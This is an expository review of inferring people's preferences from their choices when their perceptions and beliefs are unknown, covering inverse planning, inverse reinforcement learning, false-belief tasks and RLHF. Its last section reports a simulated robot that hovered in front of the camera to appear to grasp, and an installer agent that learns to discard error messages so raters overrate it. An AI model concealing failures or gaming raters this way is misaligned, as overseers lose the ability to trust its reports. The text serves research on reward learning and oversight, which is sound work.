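# Inferring what people perceive and believe, and whether inferring their preferences depends on it

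## How perception and belief come between what people want and what they do

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists, psychologists, online services and designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on it because they can record people's choices but can't directly record what people want. This is difficult because a choice also depends on what the person could see and what they believed.

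*Revealed Attention*, by Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, describes a shopper who looks only at the first page of search results and takes the best item there, though her favourite may be on the second page. An observer who sees the whole catalogue might conclude that she prefers the item she took to the one she never saw, and could easily be wrong. The paper traces this mistake to the standard "revealed preference" argument, which economists use to infer how a person ranks options from what they choose. The argument assumes that the person considered every available option.

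### From the world to an action

A percept and a belief come between the world and a person's action. A percept is whatever reaches a person's senses from where they are. Suppose a café has closed early. Someone at home across town has no percept of the locked door, but they know the café's usual hours, so they believe it is probably open. Preference enters only at the last step, when the person picks the action that looks best given that belief, which in this case is to set off for the café because they want a coffee.

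In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans use this case to warn about assuming that people have full knowledge. A learning system built on that assumption would treat the walker as knowing the café was closed, so it would naturally infer that the person likes walks and miss that they wanted coffee.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, turned the chain into a computational model and tested it against people's judgements about a student choosing among food trucks. In the model, the student sees everything in their line of sight but nothing behind a building. Their beliefs assign a probability to each possible arrangement of the world, and can change with every step as new percepts come in. The student then plans an efficient route to whatever now seems most worth having, given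 desires that stay fixed during an episode.

An observer can infer a person's beliefs either from what the person has perceived or from what the person wants and does. If the observer knows that the walker has not been near the café today, they can guess that the walker does not know about the early closing. If they know instead that the walker wants coffee, they can guess from the trip that the walker thinks the café is open. But the second method uses the preference to infer the belief, and someone trying to infer the preference does not know it yet. Perceptual access, meaning what a person can sense or has sensed earlier, is useful here because it is evidence about belief that an observer can gather without first knowing what the person wants.

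### Methods that work backwards from behaviour

Several research traditions infer what people want from what they do. The general name for this is preference inference. It uses a set of choices and an account of how people choose to produce a ranking of outcomes. The ranking is usually written as a utility, a number that is higher for better outcomes.

Inverse planning, a method from cognitive science, takes a person's movements, a map of the surroundings and a model of sensible planning, and returns a probability for each goal that could explain the movements. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animated figures walking through mazes towards one of three marked goals. In some mazes the central wall had a gap. When a figure went around the wall instead of through the gap, viewers judged it less likely to be heading for the goal to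 which the gap was a shortcut. The mathematical model gave much the same judgements. It did not represent belief separately, because the paper treated the mazes as a limiting case in which the figure perceives everything and its belief matches the environment. Fuller versions, such as the food-truck model, return probabilities for beliefs as well as goals.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the AI counterpart. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores how good each state or outcome is, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high total. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines the inverse problem as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy (its rule for acting in each state) or from its observed behaviour. The input consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the chance that each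 action leads from one state to another, and a record of which action the agent took in which state. For an expert driver, the record might pair the car's position with the driver's steering. The output is a reward function under which that driving is sensible.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and described all the reward functions that would make it so. Ramachandran and Amir combined the expert's actions with prior knowledge to get a probability distribution over reward functions. The usual set-up records each action with the actual state of the world, not the state as it appeared to the person acting. These are nearly the same for an expert parking a car in daylight, but they differ in the example of the walker and the café.

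Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements instead of demonstrations. People compare two pieces of behaviour at a time and say which they prefer. A neural network, called the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which behaviour people will favour, and a second network learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors could choose the clip they preferred, call a tie or decline to compare them. The average comparison took three to five seconds, and a task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Developers now apply the same idea to language models, with raters judging written answers, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain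 in *Understanding Large Language Models*.

### The choice rule and Bayes' rule

People do not always pick the option that seems best to them, so all of these methods need some allowance for error. The common one is the noisy-rational choice rule:

P(a | b, U) ∝ exp(β × EU(a))

Here *a* is an action, *b* is the person's belief and *U* is their utility function. The left-hand side is the probability that a person with that belief and that utility takes that action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": one computes the right-hand side for every available action and then divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. "exp" is the exponential function. EU(a) is the expected utility of the action, and for a single choice it is

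EU(a) = the sum, over every possible state s, of b(s) × U(s, a)

where b(s) is the probability the person gives to state *s* and U(s, a) is how good the action would be for them if *s* were the true state. An action can therefore have a high expected utility for the person while being useless in the world as it is.

The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks what looks better. With two options whose expected utilities are 1 and 0, the person picks the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and about 95% when β is 3. As β grows without limit, the person becomes a perfect maximiser. Christiano and colleagues used the same exponential form for their clips, with a clip's total predicted reward in place of expected utility. They also added a flat 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better.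 Their formula assigns reward to the clip itself and has no term for what the rater noticed or believed.

The choice rule runs forwards, from wants to actions. Bayes' rule turns it around:

P(U | a) ∝ P(a | U) × P(U)

P(U) is the prior, the probability the observer gave to a utility function before seeing anything. P(a | U) is the likelihood, which the choice rule supplies. P(U | a) is the posterior, the observer's revised probability after seeing the action. This short version omits *b*, so anyone who uses it has already assumed, perhaps without noticing, what the person believed. Usually they assume that the person's beliefs were true.

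What we infer about the walker's preferences depends on the belief we assume in that unstated step. If we assume the walker is certain the shop is closed, a coffee lover would expect nothing from the trip but the effort of walking, so the choice rule makes the trip unlikely for a coffee lover and more likely for someone who enjoys a stroll. The posterior then shifts towards enjoying the stroll. If we assume the walker thinks the shop is probably open, the same trip is what a coffee lover would do.

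The longer version keeps every link of the chain. In the notation used here, the rule that Baker and colleagues give for a single action is

P(s, o, b₀, b₁, U | a) ∝ P(o | s) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(a | b₁, U) × P(s, b₀, U)

Here *o* is the percept, b₀ is the person's belief before the percept and b₁ is their belief after it. From left to right, the factors in the product are the probability of the percept given the state of the world, the probability of the new belief given the percept and the old belief, the probability of the action given the new belief and the utility, and the observer's prior over everything they cannot see directly. To learn about preferences alone, the observer sums the product over all possible percepts, beliefs and states.

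*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how belief and preference interact in such a calculation. A simulated diner takes a roundabout route that avoids a donut shop and ends at a vegetarian café. The diner might have been avoiding temptation, taken the route by accident, or been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. If the diner firmly believed the noodle shop was open, the best explanation for the route is that the diner likes noodles a great deal. If the diner did not believe it was open, the route gives no information about how much the diner likes noodles.

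Evans and his co-authors argue against using β to account for such cases by treating a false belief as one more kind of error. A person with a settled false belief makes the same mistake repeatedly rather than erring at random, and an observer who treats these mistakes as noise may conclude that the person does not want the thing they keep failing to get. Steinhardt and Evans accept, however, that for a narrow task, such as picking favourite photos from a display, an observer can treat people as knowing everything relevant.

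### False-belief tasks

To use the long version of Bayes' rule, an observer has to represent a belief that the observer knows is wrong. Psychologists have a standard test for this ability. The test has to involve a false belief, because when a person's belief is true, an observer can predict their behaviour from the facts alone.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original test in 1983. Children aged three to nine followed two stories. In each, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone else then moves it to a second place. The children had to point to where the character would look on returning. According to PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of psychological traits, none of the 3–4-year-olds, 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds pointed to the first place in both stories. Poor memory explains little of the failure,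 since the 4–6-year-olds who pointed to the wrong place had forgotten the original location in only about 20% of cases.

Wimmer and Perner then gave the character a motive, either to mislead a rival about where the object was or to inform a friend. Children who had correctly identified the character's belief also worked out, 85% of the time, that the character would send the rival to the second place and the friend to the first. Because the character was mistaken about where the object was, the attempted lie would send the rival to it.

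The other classic task uses a container with unexpected contents. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer used it in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987). In the familiar version, a child sees a tube of Smarties and says that it holds sweets. The experimenter opens it to reveal pencils, closes it again, and asks what someone who has not looked inside will think it holds. Most three-year-olds answer "pencils". Many also say "pencils" when asked what they themselves thought before the tube was opened. Psychologists call it an egocentric error when someone is asked about another person's view or knowledge and answers from their own.

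In both tasks, the right answer depends on what the person has seen. The character did not see the move, and the newcomer has not seen inside the tube. Keller and Eisenmann describe a variant that Tomer Ullman devised to test language models, in which a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate" but is transparent. Anyone who looks at the bag can see the popcorn, so they would not falsely believe it contains chocolate.

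In the moved-object task, a child already knows that the character wants the object, and has to work out where the character thinks it is to predict what the character will do. Inferring someone's preferences also requires knowing what they believe, but the observer knows what the person did and has to work out what they wanted.

### Whether someone sees a thing, and how it looks to them

The psychologist John Flavell and colleagues distinguished two levels of perspective-taking. Level 1 is judging whether another person can see a thing, and Level 2 is judging how it looks from where that person is. Surtees, Apperly and Samson (2013), in *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking*, describe the founding experiments, in which three-year-olds each sat across from an adult. When a card between them had a cat on the child's side and a dog on the adult's, the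 children could report that the adult saw a dog. When a picture of a turtle lay flat on the table, right way up for the child, they could not report that the adult saw it upside down.

The age at which children appear to acquire each level of perspective-taking varies with the method used to test them. *Autistic Adults Show Similar Performance and Sensitivity to Social Cues* puts level 1 at about 18 to 24 months and level 2 at around four to five years. Level 2 is still unreliable at age four. In *What factors influence level-2 visual perspective-taking ability in 4-year-old children?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 163 four-year-olds to choose, from four pictures, the one a photographer would have taken. Scores were highest when the child and photographer shared a viewpoint, and lower when their viewpoints differed by 90 degrees than by 180.

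Part of the difficulty seems to be holding two views at once. In an earlier experiment with colour filters, which Ding and colleagues review, three-year-olds picked the object that matched an adult's view on 71% of trials. When they had to compare the adult's view with their own, they were right on 44%, which was not significantly above chance. Adults also find level 2 harder. Level 1 needs little more than tracing a line of sight, but Surtees and colleagues found that judging how a numeral looked to an on-screen figure became harder as the angle between the figure and the participant grew.

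Level 1 perspective taking helps an observer who is inferring someone's preferences work out which options that person could see, as with the shopper and her second page. Level 2 matters when both people can see the options but see them from different positions. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for "the jar on the left". If the speaker is sitting opposite, a listener who goes by their own left will pass the wrong jar, and may then wonder why the speaker does not want it.

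### Two separate questions

False-belief and perspective-taking tests try to measure whether a machine can work out what a person saw and believes. A good result on these tests does not settle whether ignoring what people perceive and believe makes a machine misread their preferences. A language model might answer every false-belief question correctly and still have learned its own reward from comparisons that took no account of the raters' beliefs. And a very simple program that does not represent beliefs may infer preferences well from people who can see all the options.

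## What choices can reveal when the chooser's view is unknown

To infer a preference from a choice with Bayes' rule, an observer has to specify how likely the choice would have been under each possible preference, and that likelihood depends on what the chooser could see.

### An object behind a screen

Suppose someone takes object A from a table while object B stands behind a screen. An observer can see both objects and, before the choice, thinks the person is equally likely to prefer either one. A person who sees both objects takes the preferred one with probability 0.9, and a person who sees only A takes A.

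A person takes A, and two observers each start out thinking the person is equally likely to prefer A or B. The first assumes the person saw B, and expects someone who prefers A to take it with probability 0.9 and someone who prefers B to take A with probability 0.1. For this observer, the probability that the person prefers A rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. The second knows the person couldn't see B, and so expects them to take A with probability 1 whichever they prefer. For this observer, the probability that the person prefers A stays at 0.5.

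A third observer gives even odds that the person could see B. Someone who prefers A would take A with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95, and someone who prefers B would take A with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. After seeing the person take A, the observer therefore puts the probability that they prefer A at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55), or about 0.63.

Now suppose the person keeps coming back, has the same view on every visit, and always takes A. The table gives each observer's probability that the person prefers A.

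| Choices of A in a row | Observer assumes B was visible | Observer knows B was hidden | Observer gives even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | over 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The third observer learns almost nothing about the person's preference after the second choice, and the estimate then slides back towards 0.5, because a long run of A's is also evidence that the screen hides B. Even someone who prefers A would take B one time in ten if they could see it, so they would choose A five times in a row only 59% of the time. Someone who cannot see B would always do so. After five choices, the third observer's probability that B was visible has fallen from 0.5 to 0.23. If B was visible, the person almost certainly prefers A, and if it was not, the choices carry no information about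 preference. Averaging over the two cases gives a probability of about 0.61 that the person prefers A.

If the person takes B on the sixth visit, the third observer learns that B was visible all along, and the probability that the person prefers *A* rises from 0.61 to over 0.999. No number of further choices of A would raise it as much.

Observing repeated choices would help if the person's view varied between them. If someone put up or removed the screen at random before each visit, out of the observer's sight, each choice would be separate evidence, and five choices of A would bring the third observer's estimate to 0.94. But people often overlook the same thing for the same reason every time, and then a longer record of their choices adds little.

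*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts, because of their flashy packet, and buys them. If a robot's model includes the cheaper, fuller packet among the options she considered, the robot will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

They then simulated people demonstrating routes across small grids to a robot that was wrong about which routes the person could choose from. The median loss was zero for every kind of error they tried. They also proved that some errors cancel out on average. This happens when the person would make the same choice from either list of options, and each list is as likely to be the person's as the robot's. Every harmful error is then matched by a helpful one in which the two lists are swapped.

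The largest losses came when the person had overlooked the best option and the person's and robot's lists each contained options missing from the other. These losses were about ten times the maximum loss from the most similar kinds of error. In the extreme case, the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list for what the person really wanted, so the robot learned the opposite preference.

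### Two boxes with their contents swapped

A missed change can reverse an inference even when the person knows about every option. Suppose a woman watches someone put chocolate in the left box and raisins in the right one. While she is out of the room, someone swaps the contents. She returns and points to the left box. As before, people have a 0.9 probability of choosing the box they believe holds the item they prefer, and the observer starts with no idea which item she prefers.

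An observer who assumes that her beliefs are true sees her ask for raisins, and gives a probability of 0.9 that she prefers them. An observer who knows that she missed the swap gives 0.9 to chocolate. If *r* is the probability that she missed the swap, the probability that she prefers chocolate is

0.9 × r + 0.1 × (1 − r)

At r = 0.5 this equals 0.5, so the observer can't infer anything about her tastes from her choice until he learns something about what she saw.

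In the screen example, the mistaken observer was overconfident but not systematically wrong. Here, the evidence favours the wrong answer. If the same thing happens on five separate days, and she never gets to look inside the box she picks, the observer who assumes her beliefs are true ends up with odds of 59,049 to 1 in favour of raisins.

A choice often has more than two possible explanations. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may wrongly believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want it for its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. The same ambiguity can arise when people rate an AI system's outputs after seeing only part of what happened.

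### Why beliefs and preferences trade off

Let *p* be the probability the woman gives to the chocolate being on the left, and let C and R be how much she values chocolate and raisins. The left box is worth pC + (1 − p)R to her, and the right box is worth pR + (1 − p)C. The difference between them is

(2p − 1) × (C − R)

Under the noisy-rational rule, her choice between the boxes depends only on this difference. An observer can learn the product from her choices but not the two factors, however often she chooses. She might be 90% sure that the chocolate is on the left and value it one unit more than raisins, or she might be 70% sure and value it two units more. She might also be 90% sure that the chocolate is on the *right* and value raisins one unit more. The product is 0.8 in all three cases.

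The same trade-off exists for any number of states and actions. Write expected utility, as before, as the sum of p(s) × u(a, s) over every state *s*, with p now standing for the person's belief. Take any other belief q that gives some probability to every state, and replace the utility u(a, s) with p(s) × u(a, s) / q(s). The new expected utility is

the sum of q(s) × [p(s) × u(a, s) / q(s)] = the sum of p(s) × u(a, s)

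The q's cancel, so each action's expected utility is unchanged. A perfect maximiser would act the same way under both descriptions, and so would a noisy chooser.

For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 10 to them if it rains and −1 if it does not, so its expected utility is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. Someone else thinks the chance is 50% and values carrying an umbrella at 4 if it rains and −1.6 if it does not, so its expected utility for them is also 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. If leaving the umbrella at home is worth zero to both, they will carry it equally often, even though the first person thinks rain is less likely and minds getting wet more.

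To separate the woman's tastes from her beliefs in the case of the boxes, the observer can offer her a choice between an open dish of chocolate and an open dish of raisins, where she can't be wrong about what she is getting. Her choice reveals C − R, provided that chocolate is worth as much to her in a dish as in a box. Alternatively, the observer can find out whether she was in the room during the swap, which determines *p* without assuming anything about her tastes.

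### Adding irrationality

So far we have assumed that the woman chooses sensibly given what she believes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer must work out both from the behaviour.

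Even an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation can't tell from this alone what the person wants, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Three odd explanations always fit. The person may want nothing and just happen to behave this way, may want to do exactly what they do and succeed every time, or may want the reverse of what they do and get every decision wrong.

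An observer who prefers simpler explanations still cannot rule out the three odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Any explanation that reproduces the behaviour must contain roughly as much information as the behaviour itself. The three odd explanations need hardly any more than that, so they are among the simplest available. Furthermore, every explanation, including the true one, has a counterpart of about the same length with the opposite reward function. The counterpart puts a minus sign in front of the reward and has the planner reverse it again.

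These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, which seems reasonable. The paper also argues that the true explanation is more complicated than the odd ones, but the evidence for this is weaker, and the paper calls it a conjecture. A true explanation would have to account for, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The paper's case does not depend on this conjecture, since the reversed explanation is enough to show that we cannot use simplicity to tell a preference from its opposite.

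A system that acts on the preferences it infers can do very badly. Drawing on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann note that if nothing constrains the reward function, then whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" concludes that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply them. The paper also points out that people often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

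The noisy-rational rule is one such assumption, but it is fairly strong, because people's mistakes are often systematic. A more modest assumption allows for one particular bias. Steinhardt and Evans simulated observers watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. An observer who assumed she was rational apart from random noise was very confident after six days that she did not care about the paper, while one who allowed that she might overweight the present never became confident of that.

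For the boxes, we can assume that people try to get what they want given what they believe, and that they believe what they have seen. This rules out the reversed explanation, that the woman pointed to the left box because she wanted raisins and thought they were there, since she had watched someone put the chocolate in it. The assumption doesn't specify what she likes, so it would apply equally well to someone with different tastes.

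### When uncertainty makes preferences easier to infer

Despite these results, preferences can be easier to infer when the person is unsure of the facts, as Laidlaw and Russell (2021) showed in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. They considered decisions between two options, one of which will turn out to be correct. For example, an emergency doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The observer wants to know how the doctor weighs treating a patient unnecessarily against failing to treat a real heart attack.

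Let *c* be the loss from treating a patient who is not having a heart attack, and 1 − *c* the loss from failing to treat one who is. (Only the ratio of the losses matters, so we can scale them to add up to one.) If the probability of a heart attack is *q*, treating has an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × *c*, and not treating has an expected loss of *q* × (1 − *c*). Treating has the smaller expected loss, or an equal one, exactly when *q* is at least *c*. So the doctor treats every patient whose risk is at least *c*, and the observer can find *c* by finding the risk at which the doctor starts to treat.

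To estimate c, the observer needs patients whose risk is close to the threshold. If every test were conclusive, all patients would have a risk of 0 or 1, so every doctor would make the same decisions whatever their value of c, and no amount of data could reveal it. If the patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formula guarantees an estimate within 0.05 of the true c, with 95% confidence, after 74 decisions. If only a tenth as many patients have risks near the threshold, the same guarantee requires about 740 decisions.

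The method also works for some doctors who do not make the best use of their information. If an observer knows that a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the observer can recalculate each patient's risk from those two measurements and needs no more decisions than for a doctor who uses all the information well. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor looked at, the method requires more data and a further technical condition. Information about the doctor's perceptual access is therefore still useful in these cases.

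The result also assumes that the doctor minimises expected cost, that the observer has the same information about each patient as the doctor, and that both know how symptoms relate to heart attacks. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that this relation is rarely known in practice, and that people may not follow expected-cost reasoning at all.

If we assume that the doctor judges risks correctly, we can infer c from the decisions without considering other combinations of belief and preference that would explain them. Suppose the decisions switch at a true risk of 20%. A doctor who judges risks correctly must have a c of 0.2. But a doctor who thinks every risk is twice what it really is, and whose c is 0.4, would switch at the same point. Their records would look identical, though the second doctor is much more worried about unnecessary treatment.

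So the observer benefits when the doctor is uncertain, but not from being unsure what the doctor believes. Whether the chooser's uncertainty helps also depends on which preference the observer wants to infer. Everyone is assumed to want the correct decision, so the observer learns nothing new from a clear case. But there is no correct choice between chocolate and raisins, and the observer learns most about someone's tastes when both are in plain view.

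### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No one will ever have a perfect account of what a person saw, believed and was capable of, so an observer needs to know whether a nearly correct account leads to a nearly correct inference about the person's preferences. Steinhardt and Evans give a reason to doubt that it does. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that models the person as enjoying boring work will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program that represents the goal correctly but has a few small errors elsewhere could easily do worse. Designers who select programs by how well they predict behaviour may therefore pick one that is wrong about what the person wants.

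Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied the question mathematically by comparing the choice rule that the observer assumes with the one that the person follows. They measured the gap by the KL divergence, which is zero when the rules give every action the same probability and grows as they become more different.

The first result concerns the worst case. When actions can vary continuously, then for any set of observations and any gap, however small, there is a possible person whose choice rule is within that gap of the assumed one but whose preferences the observer will get badly wrong, with a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible.

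Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. The observer sees the person pick 1 and infers that they like high numbers. In fact the person likes low numbers, but has a strong quirk that draws them to a tiny interval around 1. Because the interval is so small, the quirk barely changes the person's overall behaviour, but it happens to cover the one choice that the observer saw. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice, and they are probably right.

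Their second result is more reassuring. On average over the data sets that the person might produce,

(error in the inferred reward)² ≤ (2 / k) × (gap between the assumed and true choice rules)

Here the gap is the average KL divergence over the situations the person actually gets into, and *k* measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to changes in the reward. As the assumed rule approaches the true one, the upper bound on the error shrinks to zero. Because the error on the left is squared, halving the bound on the error itself requires cutting the gap to a quarter.

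The bound needs two assumptions. The first is that enough is known for an observer with the right choice rule to identify a single reward function from the data, which excludes the ambiguities described above. The second, called strong log-concavity, means roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Most ordinary behaviour seems to satisfy this second assumption, but Hong and colleagues found a simple exception. In a grid of nine squares, going up is the best move when the reward is low or high, but not when it is in between.

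They also worked out what the bound implies for a person with false beliefs about what their actions will lead to. The gap is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (error in the person's beliefs)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to each step of the future relative to the one before. In one of their own test environments there were five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, so the multiplier comes to 75,000. A bound like that shows that the error vanishes as the beliefs become accurate, but says very little about how large it will be for a person with ordinary misconceptions.

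In experiments by Hong and colleagues, small gaps between modelled and actual behaviour went with small errors in the inferred reward. This held in grids where the simulated person underestimated the chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and in a spacecraft landing game where the person misjudged how strongly the engines would push. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The inferred reward improved steadily as the researchers moved the assumed choice rule from near-perfect play towards a rule that imitated these players. However, a researcher trying to improve a model of real people does not know the correct rule to move towards, and may improve the model in some respects while making it worse in others.

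Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that an observer with unlimited data who assumes the noisy-rational rule can still identify the best behaviour for a person who follows some other rule. This holds as long as the person takes the best actions more often than any others in every situation. That condition allows for occasional false beliefs, but it excludes the woman with the boxes, who will usually pick the wrong one. Assuming that people always choose optimally gives no such guarantee if the assumption is wrong in any way. Under either assumption, for the inferred reward to recommend exactly the same behaviour as the true one, the observer must also be right about the chances that each action leads to each result.

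The authors presumed at the time that a small error about those chances would do only a little damage. Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this is not guaranteed. They also objected to how Hong and colleagues measured error, because two reward functions can be numerically very close and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders, for example if one gives a tiny reward for something and the other a tiny penalty. Skalse and Abate used a scale on which 0 means two reward functions rank all courses of action identically, 1 means they rank them in reverse, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. On this scale, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, however small the observer's error about the chances.

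The reason is again the trade-off between probabilities and values. Suppose a person is on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, drift diagonally up or drift diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 for every move to the right. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for drifting diagonally right, which also averages to 1. If moves to the left get the same values with the signs reversed, both functions lead to the same behaviour on the slippery grid. Where steps always go straight, moving right is best under the first function and moving left is best under the second. Skalse and Abate use a similar example and show that a much smaller difference in the probabilities can have the same effect for some choices of rewards.

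This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, and one bad pair defeats the guarantee. Hong and colleagues' experiments inferred only one number, either the reward for reaching a goal or the position of a landing pad. An observer who already knows that the reward comes from reaching a goal need not consider a reward function that rewards drifting diagonally. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible rewards in this way may avoid the problem, but the observer then has to be sure that the person's real preference is among those that remain.

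## Ratings from people who see only part of what happened

In RLHF, a system learns from people's comparisons of its behaviour. A system in training can change what its raters see, whereas the observer had no effect on what the shopper and the woman with the boxes saw. If behaviour that gives raters a misleading view earns better ratings, training will favour it.

### A robot hand in front of a camera

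The best-known example comes from Christiano and colleagues, who trained simulated robots on people's comparisons of short clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as though it had a grip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the raters watched from a single viewpoint, so they could not easily tell whether the hand was around the object or in front of it.

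The raters preferred clips in which the robot's hand held the object, and they chose clips in which they mistakenly believed it did. The training method treated their choices as approval of what the robot had actually done, so the robot earned a high reward for hovering without holding the object.

The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They did not need to model anyone's beliefs, because the raters could now see what they were rating. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests another remedy that doesn't change what raters see. If developers know that a rater believed the hand had grasped the object, they can treat the rating as approval of grasping rather than hovering.

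### What RLHF learns from a partial view

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what ordinary RLHF learns when raters see only part of what happened. In their examples, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer and the rater reads a log.

A run *x* is everything that happens from start to finish. Its return G(x) is the run's total reward according to the rater's values. An observation function O maps each run to a log O(x), and different runs can produce the same log.

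The rater's beliefs form a matrix B, with a row for every possible log and a column for every possible run. The entry B(x | o) is the probability that the rater gives to run *x* after reading log *o*, so each row adds up to one. These beliefs can be wrong, and the rater need not have reached them by Bayes' rule. The value of a log to the rater is

V(o) = the sum, over every run x, of B(x | o) × G(x)

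The rater compares two logs by the noisy-rational rule, with V in place of expected utility. Ordinary RLHF, however, treats each comparison as a judgement of the runs themselves. Given unlimited comparisons, it learns the following return, apart from a constant that makes no difference to which behaviour is best:

G_obs(x) = V(O(x))

G_obs is how good a run looks to the people rating it, and G is how good it actually is. Training selects the behaviour with the highest average G_obs, which may not have the highest average G.

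Lang and colleagues say that a run has an overestimation error if it looks better than it is, and an underestimation error if it looks worse. They use these errors to define two failures, neither of which requires the system to intend anything. In deceptive inflation, the system's behaviour looks better to the rater than the truly best behaviour does, and has a larger average overestimation error. In overjustification, the system's behaviour has a smaller average underestimation error than the truly best behaviour, but earns less true return. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

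They prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever training selects a behaviour that looks better than the best one but is actually worse. A behaviour's apparent return equals its true return, plus its average overestimation, minus its average underestimation. So if the selected behaviour has a higher apparent return than the best one but a lower true return, it must have more overestimation or less underestimation.

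A partial view does no harm if the rater knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about the consequences. The rater's overestimates and underestimates then cancel out on average, so the apparent return of the system's behaviour equals its true return. Lang and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic, since raters compare runs because no one knows yet how the system will behave.

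### Discarded error messages

In the first example, the agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on Nvidia's graphics chips. Installing the driver is worth 1, installing CUDA is worth 10, and a failed CUDA installation is worth −5. The agent can also run the installation with a setting that discards error messages. The rater dislikes a concealed failure slightly more than an open one, so a concealed failure is worth −6.

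If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed, and discarded the error. Suppose the rater thinks these are equally likely.

| What happened after the driver installation | True return | What the log shows about CUDA | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Success | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | Error | −4 |
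| CUDA failed, error discarded | −5 | Nothing | −2 |
| No attempt | 1 | Nothing | −2 |

If the installation works half the time, an agent that shows its errors has an average return of 3.5, and raters also judge it to be 3.5. An agent that discards its errors has an average return of 3, but raters judge it to be 4.5. Ordinary RLHF therefore teaches the agent to discard its errors, which is called deceptive inflation.

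A more suspicious rater would prevent this. If the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals a failure, they will rate it below a log that shows an error. Ordinary RLHF then selects the best behaviour without modelling what the rater saw.

However, suspicion does not help when the installation rarely works. Suppose it succeeds one time in ten, so the agent should install only the driver, for a return of 1. A rater who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values the resulting log at −4.4. The same rater gives a higher value, −2.5, to an agent that attempts the installation and shows its errors, so training selects that behavior. This is an example of overjustification, because the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to look better to the rater.

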